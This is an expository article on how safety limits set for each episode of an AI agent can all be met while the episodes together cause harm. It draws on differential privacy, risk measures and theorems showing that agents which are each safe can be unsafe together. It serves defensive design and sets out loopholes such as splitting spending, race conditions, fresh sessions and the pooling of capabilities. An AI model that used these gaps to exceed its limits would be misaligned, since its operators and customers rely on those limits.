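# Safety limits on AI agents that hold in each episode but fail across many

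## What a limit on each episode leaves open

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model connected to software tools, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as looking up a record, sending an email or paying an invoice. Companies that deploy agents put safety limits on them, which may cap the money an agent can spend, forbid it to send certain data outside the company, or keep the chance of some harmful act below a set figure. Many of these limits apply to one action or one run, but the agents run thousands of times, often in many copies at once, and the effects on customers and the public add up. An agent can obey its limit in every run while the runs together cause the harm that the limit was meant to prevent.

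Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe a purchasing agent that may spend at most $100 on any one order without approval, and at most $250 a day. Without any attacker or bug, it can place three orders of $90 that each pass the check on single orders but bring the day's spending to $270. They argue that a more accurate check on single orders would not help, because the daily limit applies to the sum of the orders, which no single order determines. Three of the four authors are from a company, runctrl.ai, and the paper goes on to propose a monitoring system, but this part of the argument is arithmetic and does not depend on that system.

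### A customer-service agent

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent on its website that may refund up to $50 per conversation. In each conversation there is a 0.1% chance that the agent discloses personal data, say by giving one customer another customer's address. Each conversation is an *episode*, meaning one run of an agent on a task, from start to finish. Both figures are limits on each episode. Suppose the shop has tested these limits thoroughly and they hold.

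*Composition* means working out the limit on the combined effect of several episodes. Refund limits add up, so the agent can pay out $50,000 over 1,000 conversations. For disclosure, the agent discloses no data in a given conversation with probability 0.999. If the conversations are independent, it discloses none in all 1,000 with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the probability that it discloses data at least once is about 63%.

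| Conversations | Largest possible refunds | Chance of at least one disclosure, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 0.1% |
| 100 | $5,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | $50,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | $250,000 | 99.3% |

Whether the $50,000 is a problem depends on who received it. If it went to 1,000 customers with broken kettles, it is an ordinary business cost. If one customer opened all 1,000 conversations, that customer has found a way to steal from the shop. The risk of disclosure also depends on who is affected. If every conversation puts a different person's data at risk, each person faces a 0.1% chance of disclosure, and only the shop faces the 63% chance of at least one. If all the conversations put the same person's data at risk, that person faces the 63% chance too.

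A limit on a total needs a *unit of account*, which is whatever the total is kept for: an episode, a session, a user, an owner or an affected person, each over some period. The *budget* is the largest total allowed for that unit, and a *charge* is the amount of harm or risk counted against the budget for one action or episode. With a budget of $200 per customer per month, a $50 refund is a charge of $50, and the fifth such refund in a month does not go through. Risk is counted the same way, except that the shop records the charge whether or not anything goes wrong. If the shop wants to keep each person's chance of disclosure under 1% a year, its agent can hold about ten conversations a year that each put that person's data at about a 0.1% risk.

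The wrong unit can make a limit worthless even inside one episode. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, consider an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note and later emails the note to an outsider. If a safety gate controls the share of *steps* that do harm, one leak in a long run of harmless steps barely registers. They call this a "control-unit mismatch" and measured it on logged runs of two mid-sized language models in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. The gate kept the harmful-step rate under its target. At three of the four settings they report, the share of episodes with harm was nevertheless the same as with no gate at all: 13.3% in two of them, 22.5% in the third. (The rules that label an event as harmful have had no independent audit, which matters more for the exact percentages than for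 the comparison.)

They propose calibrating the gate on whole episodes, so that the expected harm in a future episode stays below a chosen limit. This fixes the mismatch between steps and episodes, but the same problem recurs across many episodes. A limit of 5% per episode still allows an expected 50 harmful episodes in 1,000.

### Repeated, stateless and simultaneous episodes

An agent could keep count if the shop knew how many conversations were coming and the same agent held them one after another and remembered them all. Real deployments don't meet any of these conditions.

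A limit on each episode does not limit the number of episodes. Nobody decides in advance how many customers will write in, or how often a failed task will restart. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents built with 21 different software frameworks overran a spending budget. Typically, a retry loop costs a few cents per attempt and reaches thousands of dollars before an operator notices. Khan drew the incidents from public bug reports, so they are good evidence that independent projects keep making this mistake, but they do not show how common it is. People can also exploit the missing limit. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, points out that rules on the amount and recipient of each payment do not account for cumulative spending, so a series of valid payments can exceed the intended limit through repetition,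 splitting or timing.

A *stateless* agent starts each episode with no record of earlier or simultaneous ones. Language models normally work this way. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models that direct humanoid robots, explains that language-model services keep nothing between calls, so the calling software sends the whole history again each time. An agent therefore remembers only what the software around it supplies. If that software opens each new conversation with an empty history, an instruction to refund no customer more than $200 a month is useless, because the agent cannot tell a customer's first refund from the fifth.

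The count then has to be kept in a *ledger*, a record outside the agent of what counts against the limit. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses such a record to forbid certain combinations of actions. The surrounding infrastructure keeps a list of the agent's actions, and nothing the model writes can reset or forge it. But the list covers only one session, so the agent could still complete a forbidden combination of two actions by taking them in different sessions.

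Episodes that run at the same time can together exceed a shared limit. Say a customer has $50 left of the monthly $200 and opens two chats at once. Two copies of the agent check the ledger, both find $50, and both pay it out. If one had gone first, the other would have found nothing left. Khan attributes 11 of the catalogued incidents to this type of race and reproduced it. Concurrent code without safeguards overspent in all 30 runs, while a counter with a proper lock, which makes each copy wait its turn, overspent in none. The guarantee in *Bounded Agents* likewise assumes that the system admits actions one at a time.

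A lock is enough when the harm is a sum, but it may not be when the agents in a *fleet* (all the copies or agents that act at the same time for one *principal*, here the shop) can also influence one another. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) models agents that send each other messages and proves that two of them can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe system. Testing each agent alone would give both a charge of zero, so the total would be zero even though the system is unsafe.

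### Differential privacy

Researchers who publish statistics about people met this problem well before AI agents existed. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, describes an employer who pays for health benefits and regularly sees how many employees are receiving prenatal care. Each count is harmless by itself, but if the count rises by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer can infer that she is probably receiving prenatal care.

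The releases can even come from different sources. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, imagine two hospitals that each publish anonymised patient records. Both use k-anonymity, a method that blurs details such as age and postcode until every patient looks the same as at least k − 1 others. Alice's employer knows her age, her postcode and that she visited both hospitals. Four records in one table could be hers, and six in the other. Only one illness, AIDS, appears in both groups, so the employer can infer that Alice has it. Each hospital met its own standard, and neither needed to know that the other existed. Two stateless agents could harm the same person in the same way.

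*Differential privacy* is a guarantee designed to survive this. It applies to a randomised algorithm M that takes a dataset and releases some output, typically a statistic with random noise added. Two datasets are *neighbouring* if they differ in at most one person's entry. In the form that Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, give, M is differentially private with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if, for all neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

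Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ is zero, the inequality limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so changing one person's entry can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. The limit applies in both directions because x and x′ can be swapped.

The *privacy loss* measures what one particular output a gives away. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, define it as the logarithm of a ratio:

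loss(a) = log( Pr[M(x) = a] / Pr[M(x′) = a] ).

Randomised response, an old survey technique, is an example. A program holds one person's yes-or-no answer, reports it correctly with probability 3/4 and reports the opposite with probability 1/4. A reported "yes" is three times as likely if the true answer is yes than if it is no, so the loss is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and the program is differentially private with ε = 1.1 and δ = 0. A loss of zero would mean that the output fits both datasets equally well, while a large positive loss is strong evidence for x. The loss is defined as a logarithm because logarithms add when ratios multiply, so losses can be added up and counted against a limit.

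The guarantee includes δ because many useful algorithms have a few very rare outputs that reveal a great deal, and without δ it would rule those algorithms out. Steinke describes δ as a failure probability and suggests values of 10^-6 or less, with ε around 1. This description is slightly loose. If the loss stays at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds, but the inequality guarantees such a bound on the loss only with somewhat worse values of ε and δ.

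Suppose a conversation with the shop's agent reveals nothing about a given person 99.9% of the time and prints that person's record the other 0.1%. The agent satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, but this δ is a thousand times Steinke's ceiling of 10^-6. Over a thousand independent conversations, the chance of a disclosure is about 63% at δ = 0.001, compared with about 0.1% at δ = 10^-6.

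Differential privacy is the best-developed theory of limits that must hold under repetition, partly because its guarantee does not depend on what else an attacker knows. In the standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) describe the guarantee as a promise to each person in the data that taking part will not affect them, whatever other studies or datasets exist. Ganta and colleagues proved a version of this guarantee for the form of differential privacy with δ, and ran their attack on census data to confirm that k-anonymity and two of its refinements lack it. Two hospitals that used differential privacy could publish without consulting each other, and the combined leak would still be bounded.

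Privacy researchers also gave up early on the hope that a limit could hold forever. Dwork and Roth state what they call the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery: overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy, whatever the method of protection. The allowance for such answers is therefore finite, and Steinke compares it to a sum of money that a designer divides among the parts of a system. Dwork and Roth give two reasons why it fails to watch the sequence of questions and block the one that would complete a leak. A refusal can itself reveal the secret, and if the questions are rich enough, there may be no procedure for deciding whether two of them form an attack. Differential privacy instead counts every answer against the allowance, even when the question is harmless.

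The US standards institute NIST finalised guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees in March 2025. It calls the technology relatively mature and notes that large technology companies and the Census Bureau use it. Rogers and colleagues started the line of work closest to the situation of agents, where neither the number of steps nor the privacy loss at each step is fixed beforehand. Papers such as *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (2026) are still extending that work.

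All of this relies on a provable ε for each release, which agents lack. The designer of a private algorithm chooses the noise and can prove that ε. The shop's disclosure rate is measured in tests and may be wrong or may change with the customers, and its refunds are sums of money with no probability ratio in them. The accounting methods can carry over to agents, but the amount to count for each episode has to be determined another way.

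### The designer's choices

To limit total harm across episodes, a designer has to decide how the harm adds up, whose total the limit covers, and how long before the budget renews. If the designer knows beforehand how many times agents will draw on the budget and how much they will use each time, composition theorems can bound the total before any agent starts. Otherwise, the designer has to keep a running account and decide how it treats agents that act at the same time. Constrained reinforcement learning can train an agent to stay within a total, but if the agent is stateless, something outside it still has to enforce the limit. Finally, someone has to check that the total stayed within the limit.

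## Write down how the harm adds up

The shop's refunds and its risk of disclosure grow in different ways over many conversations. For each kind of harm, the designer has to write down the rule for combining the harm from each episode into a total.

The right rule depends on what the charge measures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes compliance (whether an agent followed its rules) from severity (how bad the consequences were). In one of its examples, an agent changes a caller's booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered the booking reference. The agent has broken a rule even if nobody is harmed. In another, one agent occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, while a second permanently deletes documents from a shared drive. If both fail equally often, a limit on damage is needed to distinguish them, because their chance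 of failure is the same.

### Five rules

Money combines as a *sum*. If episode i costs cᵢ, the limit for a budget B is

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B.

The shop's refunds and its staff hours add up in this way, and so, in the simplest case, does the ε of differential privacy.

If each person can be harmed in only one episode, the worst-affected person suffers the *maximum* harm from any single episode, max(c₁, …, cₙ). Suppose an agent deals with each customer once and can overcharge them by at most $20. Then no customer loses more than $20, however many customers there are. But the shop has to repay them all, so its loss is the sum, up to $20,000 for 1,000 customers. A returning customer's losses also add up, so the maximum no longer applies to them.

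For rare accidents, the usual quantity is the chance of *at least one violation*. If n episodes are independent and each has a violation with probability p, this chance is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ n·p.

The right-hand side is the *union bound*. It is never too low, because adding the separate probabilities counts any case with several violations more than once. At p = 0.1%, it gives 1% for 10 conversations (the exact figure is 0.996%) and 10% for 100 (exact: 9.5%). For 1,000 conversations it gives 100%, which is useless as a limit.

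Unlike the exact formula, the union bound doesn't require disclosures in different conversations to be independent. Suppose a single software fault makes the agent disclose data either in all 1,000 conversations or in none. The chance of at least one disclosure is then only 0.1%, but the expected number of disclosures is still one, the same as if they were independent.

An agent's chance of a violation can also change with what has happened so far, so *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) conditions the chance on the complete history. It counts opportunities for a violation, such as requests that touch personal data, rather than turns of dialogue, so a long chat about delivery times adds nothing to the count. If the chance at each opportunity is at most p, whatever came before, then the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, even when the opportunities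 depend on one another. The paper also classes an episode as unsafe once a violation occurs, even if someone later repairs the damage.

Some harms occur only on the *completion of a set*. Let F be the set of pieces that together do harm, and Sᵢ the pieces that episode i releases. The harm occurs once

F ⊆ S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system that stores a secret as k shares, and anyone who has all k can reconstruct it. The system may output a share, but it must not output all k across all its executions. Assigning each share a fixed amount of harm describes this poorly, because whichever share is output last completes the secret. The two hospitals that together revealed Alice's illness are a less tidy case of the same rule.

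Under *influence*, one episode changes the conditions in which the next one runs. If episode i starts in condition sᵢ and the agent takes actions aᵢ, then

harm of episode i = h(sᵢ, aᵢ), and sᵢ₊₁ = g(sᵢ, aᵢ).

The booking agent that skipped the identity check might also mark the caller as verified. That call causes no harm, but on the next one the agent reads the mark and gives out account details it would otherwise have withheld. Influence also undermines the other four rules, because the estimates of harm and probability that go into them usually come from tests that start with clean records.

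### When a limit on each episode is enough

A *history* is a series of episodes. A limit on each episode is enough if every history made of permitted episodes is also permitted. This is guaranteed when the permitted histories are *closed under joining*, meaning that appending any permitted history to another produces a permitted history. A single permitted episode is already a permitted history, so any number of them can be joined and the result will still be permitted.

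The converse holds if episodes can only add harm. Every episode in a permitted history is then permitted on its own, so joining two permitted histories gives a longer series of permitted episodes. If the limit on each episode is enough, that longer history is permitted too.

| Rule and limit | Closed under joining? | With at most N episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum at most B | Only if B = 0 | Enough to limit each episode to B/N |
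| Maximum at most c | Yes | Enough to limit each episode to c |
| Chance of at least one violation at most R | Only if R = 0 | Enough to limit each episode's chance to R/N |
| Never complete a set of k pieces | No, for k of 2 or more | Enough if each episode releases at most m pieces and N·m < k |
| No harm, under influence | Only if every permitted episode leaves safe conditions for the next | The cap does not help once N is 2 or more |

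The zeros in the table are why outright bans work so well. An agent that never pays refunds pays none in a million conversations. "No disclosure has occurred" is also closed under joining, since joining two histories without a disclosure gives a longer history without one. But the shop can only promise a small chance of disclosure, and small chances add up. Two independent batches of conversations, each with a 0.8% risk, have a combined risk of about 1.6%, which exceeds a 1% limit.

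Capping the number of episodes makes three of the failing rules work, but it has drawbacks. With a budget of $200 and at most four conversations, a limit of $50 per conversation is safe, but it denies a refund to a customer with a broken $120 kettle. To keep the chance of any disclosure under 1% over 1,000 conversations, the shop would need a rate of 0.001% per conversation, a hundredth of its current rate. The cap also has to be enforced, and a stateless agent cannot count its episodes or its refunds.

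Set completion doesn't need the cap if the agent withholds the same share in every episode, because the shares it releases can then never complete the secret, however often it runs. With several forbidden sets, the agent has to withhold at least one piece of each, even on the many occasions when releasing those pieces would do no harm.

Influence requires a different kind of argument, which researchers who prove programs correct have used for decades. *A Generic Logic for Proving Linearizability (Extended Version)* (2016) includes a version of it: if a step is safe when it starts in condition p, and always ends in condition p, then repeating it any number of times is safe. For the booking agent, p could be "every account marked as verified belongs to a customer who passed the check". Nobody can prove that a language model preserves such a condition, but ordinary software can review the marks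 after each episode and delete any that lack a completed check. A cap is no substitute, because the first episode may leave conditions in which the second does any amount of harm.

If an average stays under a limit in every episode, it also stays under that limit when the episodes are combined. Clarkson and Schneider compare a limit on the mean response time in each execution with a limit on the mean over all executions. If every execution has a mean under one second, the mean over all of them is also under one second. A limit on the *rate* of harm holds across episodes for the same reason, which is misleading because it doesn't limit the total harm. At a disclosure rate of 0.1%, a million conversations produce about 1,000 disclosures.

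Even if software can check a limit one run at a time, runs that each satisfy the limit can break it when joined. Clarkson and Schneider consider the rule that a system may not write to the network after it reads a file. If each run is checked separately, a run that only reads passes, and so does a later run that only writes, but together they contain a write after a read. This matters only if something from the file outlasts the first run.

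The limit on shares is harder still, because no single run shows whether the system meets it. Clarkson and Schneider call such a limit a *hyperproperty*, a property of a whole set of runs. They prove that a tester can check the limit on k shares by treating k copies of the system, running side by side, as one larger system. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) ranks similar limits by how many runs a checker must consider together. A ban on completing any secret, whatever its number of shares, can't be ranked this way, because no fixed number of runs is enough.

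These definitions cover every run that the system *could* produce. Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who can reset and rerun the system at any time, like a customer who keeps opening new chats with a stateless agent. A system that can release any one share per run therefore breaks the limit before anyone has collected all the shares. A ledger can allow more, because it records only the shares actually released and can block the last one.

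### Two theorems about safe agents that are unsafe together

Two 2026 papers proved that checking AI agents individually does not guarantee that they are safe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) deals with set completion. It models capabilities, such as access to a database, and rules by which some capabilities make others available. Suppose the only rule is that capabilities u₁ and u₂ together give f, a forbidden capability. An agent with only u₁ and an agent with only u₂ are each safe because neither can reach f alone, but they can reach it by pooling their capabilities.

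This cannot happen in a pairwise graph, where an arrow from one capability to another means having the first is enough to get the second. Two agents in such a graph cannot together reach any capability that neither could reach alone. A safety tool that stores dependencies as arrows between single capabilities would therefore miss the danger. Spera acknowledges that a designer could add an artificial node for "u₁ and u₂ together".

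Spera also calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and says that the phenomenon is not new, since security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. The theorem assumes that capabilities last once an agent has them. This can hold even for a stateless agent, because the person who receives its answers can keep them or save them in a shared file. The model also requires a complete list of the rules and the forbidden capabilities, which is hard to write for an agent that can browse the web and write its own code.

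Given such a list, a program can easily check the agents together. It pools their capabilities, applies the rules until no new capabilities appear, and looks for a forbidden one. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the list. Removing capabilities never makes a safe set unsafe, so the program has to run again only when an agent joins, gains a capability or gets a new rule.

Some of the paper's other claims are too strong. Spera writes that an architecture which checks components individually and then combines them has no formal guarantee of safety. The theorem proves only that some safe agents are unsafe together. If no agent can ever obtain u₂, the agents in the example are safe in any number. Spera also states that deciding whether a given set of capabilities is a smallest unsafe one is coNP-complete, and so presumably intractable for large systems. This looks like a mistake,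 because the paper's own fast algorithm can decide it by checking the whole set, then checking it again with each member removed in turn. Listing all the smallest unsafe sets may still be hard, since there can be exponentially many.

Spera examined 900 recorded tool-use tasks from two public benchmarks and found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of them. An automated rule did much of the labelling, with hand checks on a tenth of the tasks, and a replication on two further benchmarks was still pending. Most joint dependencies are harmless, such as a travel agent that needs both flight and hotel prices before it can offer a package. The 42.6% figure shows that pairwise graphs leave out a lot of ordinary structure, but it does not measure how often safe agents combine into unsafe ones.

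The result in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* concerns influence. The paper calls a property *compositional* if a system has it whenever each of its agents has it alone. To show that safety is not compositional, the paper constructs senders and receivers, each with a number. A sender sends its number and stops. A receiver runs a dangerous program if it receives its own number, and otherwise stops. Each agent is safe alone, because a sender runs no programs and a receiver on its own gets no messages. A sender and a receiver together are unsafe exactly when their numbers match.

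Therefore, no list of approved agents can be right for every pair. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so an accurate list would have to include all four agents. But then it would also approve sender 1 with receiver 1, which is unsafe. A company could still use a more cautious list that rejects every such receiver, but it would lose some safe pairs.

The proof depends on a narrow definition of safety, under which an agent tested alone must be safe for any starting input but receives no messages later. A tester who also simulated messages could expose a receiver by trying the right number. The paper covers this case with a further construction, in which neither agent would request a dangerous program whatever it had read, but the harmless programs they do run combine into a dangerous one. A monitor that reads everything the agents have read could treat the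 group as one large agent. With finite memory and running time, that agent's safety is decidable in principle, but the number of steps in the paper's procedure grows exponentially with the number of agents in the group.

Both theorems apply to episodes as well as agents if something passes between the episodes. For example, a note in a customer's file can serve as the sender's message, and the agent that reads it next week is the receiver. Neither theorem shows how often real agents combine in this way.

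### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Even when harm is just a sum of money, a poor measure of *risk* can hide it. A company might require that an agent cause no loss in at least 95% of episodes. In finance, the 95% *value-at-risk* is the smallest amount that losses stay at or below with at least 95% probability, so this company requires a 95% value-at-risk of zero.

Two independent bets each lose 100 with probability 4%. Each has a 95% value-at-risk of zero, because it loses nothing 96% of the time. The chance that neither loses is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, so the pair loses something with probability 7.84%, and its value-at-risk is 100. For a hundred such bets, the individual values-at-risk still add up to zero, but the combined value-at-risk is 700.

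Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of risk should have. One is *subadditivity*, which requires that the risk of two things together never exceed the sum of their separate risks:

ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

A company that wants to count each episode against its risk budget separately needs this property. Otherwise, the amounts it counts can all fit within the budget while the total risk exceeds it.

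The same problem can arise when failures are not independent. In *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001) describe two bonds that never default together. Each bond has a value-at-risk of 8.9, but a portfolio of both has a value-at-risk of 27.8. They also note that value-at-risk shows no danger in a portfolio that usually earns a little and very rarely loses a great deal. Many agents have the same profile, with thousands of small benefits and an occasional disaster.

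Their alternative is *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For a single bet, the worst 5% consists of the 4% of cases that lose 100 and another 1% that lose nothing, so the average is 80. For the pair, it consists of the 0.16% of cases in which both bets lose, for a loss of 200, and another 4.84% with a loss of 100:

(0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2.

This is well under 80 + 80. Acerbi and colleagues prove that expected shortfall is subadditive for every distribution of losses, even if the losses aren't independent. The company can therefore add up the expected shortfalls of its episodes to get an upper limit on the expected shortfall of the total loss, though often a loose one. But the proof uses each episode's losses as they occur when the episodes are combined, so a figure from testing an episode alone is no use if one episode influences the next.

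The exact definition matters when losses come in lumps. A tempting shortcut is to average all losses at or above the value-at-risk, but Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that this version is not subadditive in general. It fails for the two bets:

| Measure, at 95% | One bet | Sum for two bets | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average loss at or above value-at-risk | 4 | 8 | 102 |
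| Expected shortfall | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |

Because the value-at-risk is zero, the shortcut averages over every case, including the 96% with no loss, and gives 4. Expected shortfall always averages over exactly the worst 5% of cases, even if that sometimes means counting only some of the cases with the same loss. Harm from agents is usually distributed like this, because most episodes cause no harm.

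Bank regulators made the same switch in 2016, when the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, moved from value-at-risk to expected shortfall in its market risk rules. The committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, which replaced those rules, still uses expected shortfall. The legal scholar Chen points out that expected shortfall combines risks properly, but that regulators can check value-at-risk forecasts more reliably against past results. Forecasts of expected shortfall are likely to be even harder to check for agents, because they depend on the size of the rarest and most severe harms, and a test may contain only a handful of those harms.

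## Choose whose total is limited

Suppose the shop's agent has the same refund limit and disclosure risk as before and holds 1,000 independent conversations in a month. Of its customers, 940 write in once and 12 write in five times. Each conversation puts only that customer's data at risk.

| Total kept for | Largest possible refunds | Chance of at least one disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | $50 | 0.1% |
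| A customer who wrote once | $50 | 0.1% |
| A customer who wrote five times | $250 | 0.5% |
| The shop | $50,000 | 63% |

A customer who wrote once is affected only by that conversation, while the shop pays the total for all 1,000. Limiting one customer's total does little to limit the shop's, and vice versa. If only the shop has a budget, one customer could take all of it. If each customer has a budget of $200 and the shop has none, the shop can still pay out $49,400, because only the 12 frequent customers reach their limit.

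### Four tests for a unit of account

A good unit of account meets four conditions. Someone must bear the unit's total harm, or limiting that total protects nobody. New units must be hard to create, or anyone who uses up one unit's budget will start another unit. The system must recognise which unit each charge belongs to. Events in one unit should not change the harm in another.

The table applies these tests to nine candidates. A session here is a period of use during which the software keeps the history, and it may contain several episodes.

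| Unit | Harm felt there? | Hard to multiply? | Recognisable? | Free of leaks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Only if one action does all the harm | No | Yes | No |
| Episode | Only if one episode does all the harm | No | Yes | No |
| Session | Only if one session does all the harm | No | Yes | No |
| Agent copy | No | No | Yes | No |
| Task | Sometimes | No | Only with a clear start and end | No |
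| User account | Often | Only if accounts cost something | Yes | Not if one person has several |
| Principal | Yes, for costs and liability | Mostly | Usually | Mostly |
| All copies of a model | Yes, for faults the copies share | Yes | Only by the model's provider | Mostly |
| Affected person | Yes | Yes | Often not | Mostly, though people share addresses |

The small units fail mainly because it is easy to create more of them. The purchasing agent spent $270 by taking three actions, each a $90 order. A customer who opens a new chat starts a new episode and a new session, and a company that gives each of 100 copies of an agent $250 a day has allowed $25,000 a day. Tasks also have vague boundaries. When an agent divides a job among helpers, each helper may get a new budget for what is still one job. Small units are still useful for containing accidents, since a cap of $50 per conversation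 limits the loss when one conversation goes wrong.

User accounts are better if opening one takes more than an email address, but the person at risk may not be the account holder. Someone who receives gifts from five customers has an address in the orders of five accounts, and may have no account. If the shop keeps its disclosure budget per account, it counts five small risks to the customers and no risk to the recipient, whose address could be disclosed.

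A total for all copies of a model matters when the copies share a fault. If one phrase tricks a model into disclosing data, it probably tricks every copy in every shop. No single shop can see the total across all shops, and the company that runs the model could keep it only if the shops reported their incidents.

The remaining options are to limit the total for each affected person or for the principal. People bear the harm and can't be duplicated to get a fresh limit, although software often cannot tell which person a request concerns or who is behind it. A principal such as the shop bears the costs and the liability, and splitting a company into subsidiaries takes far more effort than opening a chat. A designer therefore needs to keep at least two totals across the same runs, one for each affected person and one for the principal, and an action should go ahead only if it keeps both totals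 within their limits.

### The privacy unit and disjoint composition

Differential privacy requires this choice at the outset because its guarantee compares two datasets that differ in one *privacy unit*. The definition given earlier used one person's entry as the unit. Some systems use one record, such as a conversation, which protects people with many records much less. Changing one record multiplies the probability of an output by at most e^ε, so changing k records multiplies it by at most e^(kε). With ε = 0.1 per conversation, that maximum factor is about 1.1 for a customer with one conversation and 148 for a customer with 50.

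*Attribution Level 1* (2026), from the web standards consortium W3C, is a draft standard for measuring which advertisements led to purchases. Its privacy unit combines one person's browser profile, one site that asks for information, and one week. W3C calls a single person the ideal unit but says that no useful system can guarantee that its unit matches one person exactly. Each browser keeps its own budget, so a person who uses two browsers has two budgets. The draft makes the unit no smaller than a site because different addresses within one site can share cookies. If each address had its own budget, the site could collect information under several addresses and combine it.

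When two algorithms read different people's data, their privacy losses do not add up for anyone. This is *disjoint composition*, which the literature calls parallel composition. Say M₁ reads dataset x₁ and M₂ reads x₂, with independent noise. The probability of seeing outputs a and b is

Pr[M₁(x₁) = a] · Pr[M₂(x₂) = b].

Changing one person's entry in x₁ changes only the left-hand factor, by at most e^ε₁, and changing one in x₂ changes only the right-hand factor, by at most e^ε₂. The guarantee for every person is therefore max(ε₁, ε₂). If both algorithms use the same person's data, both factors can change and the bound is ε₁ + ε₂. W3C relies on the maximum when it treats the ads a browser recorded each week as a separate database with its own budget.

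The argument holds only if the groups are fixed. If the shop divides its customers by region, and changing Alice's entry moves her from north to south, both datasets change and the bound is a sum again. Each dataset must also be independent of what the other algorithm released. If the shop publishes statistics about the north and customers in the south change their behaviour in response, the southern data will contain information about the north.

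### Individual accounting

Under ordinary differential privacy, each query uses up the same amount of privacy budget for everyone in a dataset, set by the person whose data could affect the answer most. Under *individual accounting*, it uses up each person's budget only according to what their own data could have contributed. Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues proposed individual accounting for the W3C system in an earlier paper, and their *Big Bird* (2026) describes how it works there.

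A news site shows an ad for shoes, and the browser stores a note of it. When the user buys shoes, the shoe shop asks the browser for a report on the ads that came before. The browser encrypts the report, and a separate service adds up many such reports, adds noise and releases only the total. The browser deducts from its budget only for weeks in which it stored a relevant ad, so a buyer who never saw one pays nothing. Otherwise the charge is at most

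(value / maxValue) · ε,

where *value* is the worth the shop assigns to this purchase and *maxValue* the most it assigns to any. With ε = 0.2, a purchase of 75 and a maximum of 150, each relevant week pays 0.1.

The shop's limit on disclosure allows about ten conversations a year per person. If every conversation counted against every customer's limit, the agent could have only about ten conversations a year in total. If each conversation counted only against the limit of the customer whose record the agent opens, it could have about ten with each customer. But this way of counting is accurate only if the agent can't reach the other records. If it can search the whole customer database, a caller could try to get anyone's record, so the conversation should count against everyone's limit.

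Under individual accounting, the remaining budget is private because it depends on the person's data. The W3C system therefore never announces a refusal. When a budget runs out, the browser leaves that week's ads out of the report, and encryption makes an empty report look like any other. An agent that tells a caller "I can't open this record again this year" reveals that people keep asking about the record.

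### Separate budgets for each querier

A *querier* is a company that the W3C system runs queries for, such as the shoe shop. The system gives each querier its own budget for each browser. Its designers knew that companies could collude by pooling what they learn. Tholoniat and colleagues prove that the guarantee for each querier can fail even if no one colludes.

The model has several queriers that share one database, and it proceeds in steps. At each step, new data may arrive, and it may depend on all queriers' past results, as when a company shows different ads after a measurement. Each querier then chooses a query using only its own past results, which rules out collusion. The query runs if it fits within the querier's own budget and any shared limit. Otherwise the querier gets an empty answer. A hidden bit decides whether one particular record is in the data, and a querier's privacy loss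 measures how much its results reveal about that bit. A budget of ε is supposed to keep this loss at or below ε.

In one theorem, there are n + 1 queriers and no shared limit. Tholoniat and colleagues construct a case in which the last querier's loss is

ε + nε′, with ε′ > 0.

The excess grows in proportion to the number of other queriers. In the proof, the database starts with either one record or none. Each of the first n queriers uses its budget on a noisy count, and one new record enters the database for each answer above ½. The last querier then takes a noisy count of all the records. The noise in that count can hide a difference of one record, but the two possible databases now differ by many records.

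With ε = 1 and ten other queriers, each answer exceeds ½ with a probability of about 30% if the original record is absent and 70% if it is present. The last querier therefore counts about three records in one case and eight in the other, before noise. The proof gives

ε′ = ln[ (p + (1 − p)e^ε) / (pe^ε + 1 − p) ], where p = ½e^(−ε/2).

This is about 0.37 for ε = 1, so the last querier's loss is about 4.7. One person's data can then make an outcome more than 100 times as likely, although the budget of 1 was meant to limit that factor to 2.7.

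No real market turns each measurement into exactly one new record, so the theorem doesn't show that losses are usually this large. But one company's measurements do ordinarily change which ads people see, and what people do next becomes another company's data. The same thing happens when agents share files. If a delivery agent writes a summary into Alice's file, a refund agent with a separate budget can disclose what the delivery agent learned.

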